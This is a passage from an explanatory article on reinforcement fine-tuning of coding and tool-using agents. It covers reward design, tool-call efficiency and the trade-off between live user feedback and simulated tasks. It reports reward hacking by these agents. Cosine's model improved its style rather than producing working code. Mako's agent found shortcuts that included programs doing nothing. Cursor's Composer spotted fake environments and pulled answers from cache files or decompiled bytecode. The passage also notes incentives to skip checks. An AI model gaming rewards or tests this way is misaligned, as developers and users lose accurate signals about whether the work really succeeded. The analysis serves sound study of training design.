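As the speakers describe them, neither Cognition's reward nor Qodo's penalized tool calls. Both agents still took fewer steps, even though Qodo's reward for finding more facts might have encouraged more searching. This is probably because a model new to a company's tools calls them too often or with bad inputs, and training on correctness alone removes some of that waste. Cognition's agent also learned to launch many calls in parallel at the first step, much as SWE-grep did under a limit on turns. These results are evidence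 that training on a company's own tools can save time, but they provide little evidence about what a cost term adds.

Some of the saving came from eliminating very long runs. Before training, Qodo's agent occasionally made more than 15 calls on one question. Afterwards those runs disappeared, and most questions took two to four calls. Cosine, which builds coding agents, had runs of more than 100 messages, and these largely disappeared too. Avoiding very long runs may matter more to a waiting user than reducing the average.

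Cosine's experience also supports gating. It first gave partial credit for attempts, and the model began to improve its style and tone instead of producing working code. Cosine then gave no reward unless the code passed its tests. If it passed, a judge model could add or subtract points for style, and the agent could earn more by having run tests and inspected the output before reporting success. A bonus for checking could offset the pressure from a cost term to skip checks, though OpenAI's staff don't report how often the checks caught an error.

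Many attempts earned nothing under the strict gate, so Cosine needed larger batches and more compute to get enough successes. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail one for a similar reason. The two approaches are compatible if the smooth part of the reward measures progress towards working code, which Cosine's partial credit evidently didn't.

Another customer, Mako, rewarded an agent for writing fast programs for graphics processors. The agent found seven kinds of shortcut, including programs that did nothing. Mako added a judge model that scored these shortcuts zero, and a separate check that the generated program existed and ran. The reward was for the program's speed, not the agent's, but in both cases doing nothing is the quickest option unless the correctness check rules it out.

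Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI and its customers, who had reason to present their successes. TensorZero, which makes software for this kind of work, tested the public version on o4-mini. Its *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* reports a case in which the training made performance worse. Training cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning on equivalent data. Outside tests are now harder to run because OpenAI closed the platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it.

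### Live feedback compared with simulated tasks

Simulations reproduce a computer much better than they reproduce the person using it. Public coding benchmarks also tend to describe tasks in more detail than users do. The median task description is 390 characters in CursorBench, which draws on real sessions by Cursor's engineers, while the medians for the public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison range from 1,185 to 3,055. A user who wrote a vague request can tell that the agent misread it, or that it edited code when it should only have answered a question, but a test suite usually can't detect these mistakes.

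A model may also behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Composer 2.5 found some elaborate tricks in training tasks where Cursor had removed a feature from a codebase and the agent had to rebuild it. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Real requests seldom come with such traces of the answer.

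Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users object when they don't get what they need. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing. It is less convincing for the clarifying questions, because the reward built from users' behaviour encouraged the agent to ask them, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring.

**Users also can't react to defects they haven't seen.** Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit breaks another part of the program and nobody notices until the following week, it has already counted as a success. In the bug-fixing example, skipping the full test suite lowered the success rate by four percentage points, and many of those failures could go unnoticed for more than an hour. A simulated task can run the full suite immediately and penalise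 the agent for the failure. Live feedback is therefore a poor substitute for tests when a cost term gives the agent an incentive to skip a check.

Cursor runs evaluations before each release, which should catch large losses. Small losses are harder to catch because a five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week. If each release lowered some unrewarded quality by 0.1 points, comparing it with the previous one would not show the change, but the loss would reach 3.3 points by the end of the week. Comparing each release with a fixed older version as well as the previous one would expose the drift. The evaluations also have to stay separate from the training data. Cursor found that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally gone into Grok 4.5's training, which gave that model an advantage on CursorBench.

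Tools that change the outside world are also hard to simulate. An agent that issues refunds can't practise on real customers, so developers build simulated tools. Hang says these work reasonably well for teaching an agent to form its calls correctly, but poorly for teaching it to reason about what a search returns. Training on live use gives the agent real tools and real results, but users bear its mistakes.

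Cursor weighted the training of a more recent model, Grok 4.7, towards problems that take many hours. Jackson and colleagues expect users of such agents to give feedback less often but more clearly, because they will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. One verdict on several hours of work would cover hundreds of calls, so it would be harder to tell which were worth making.
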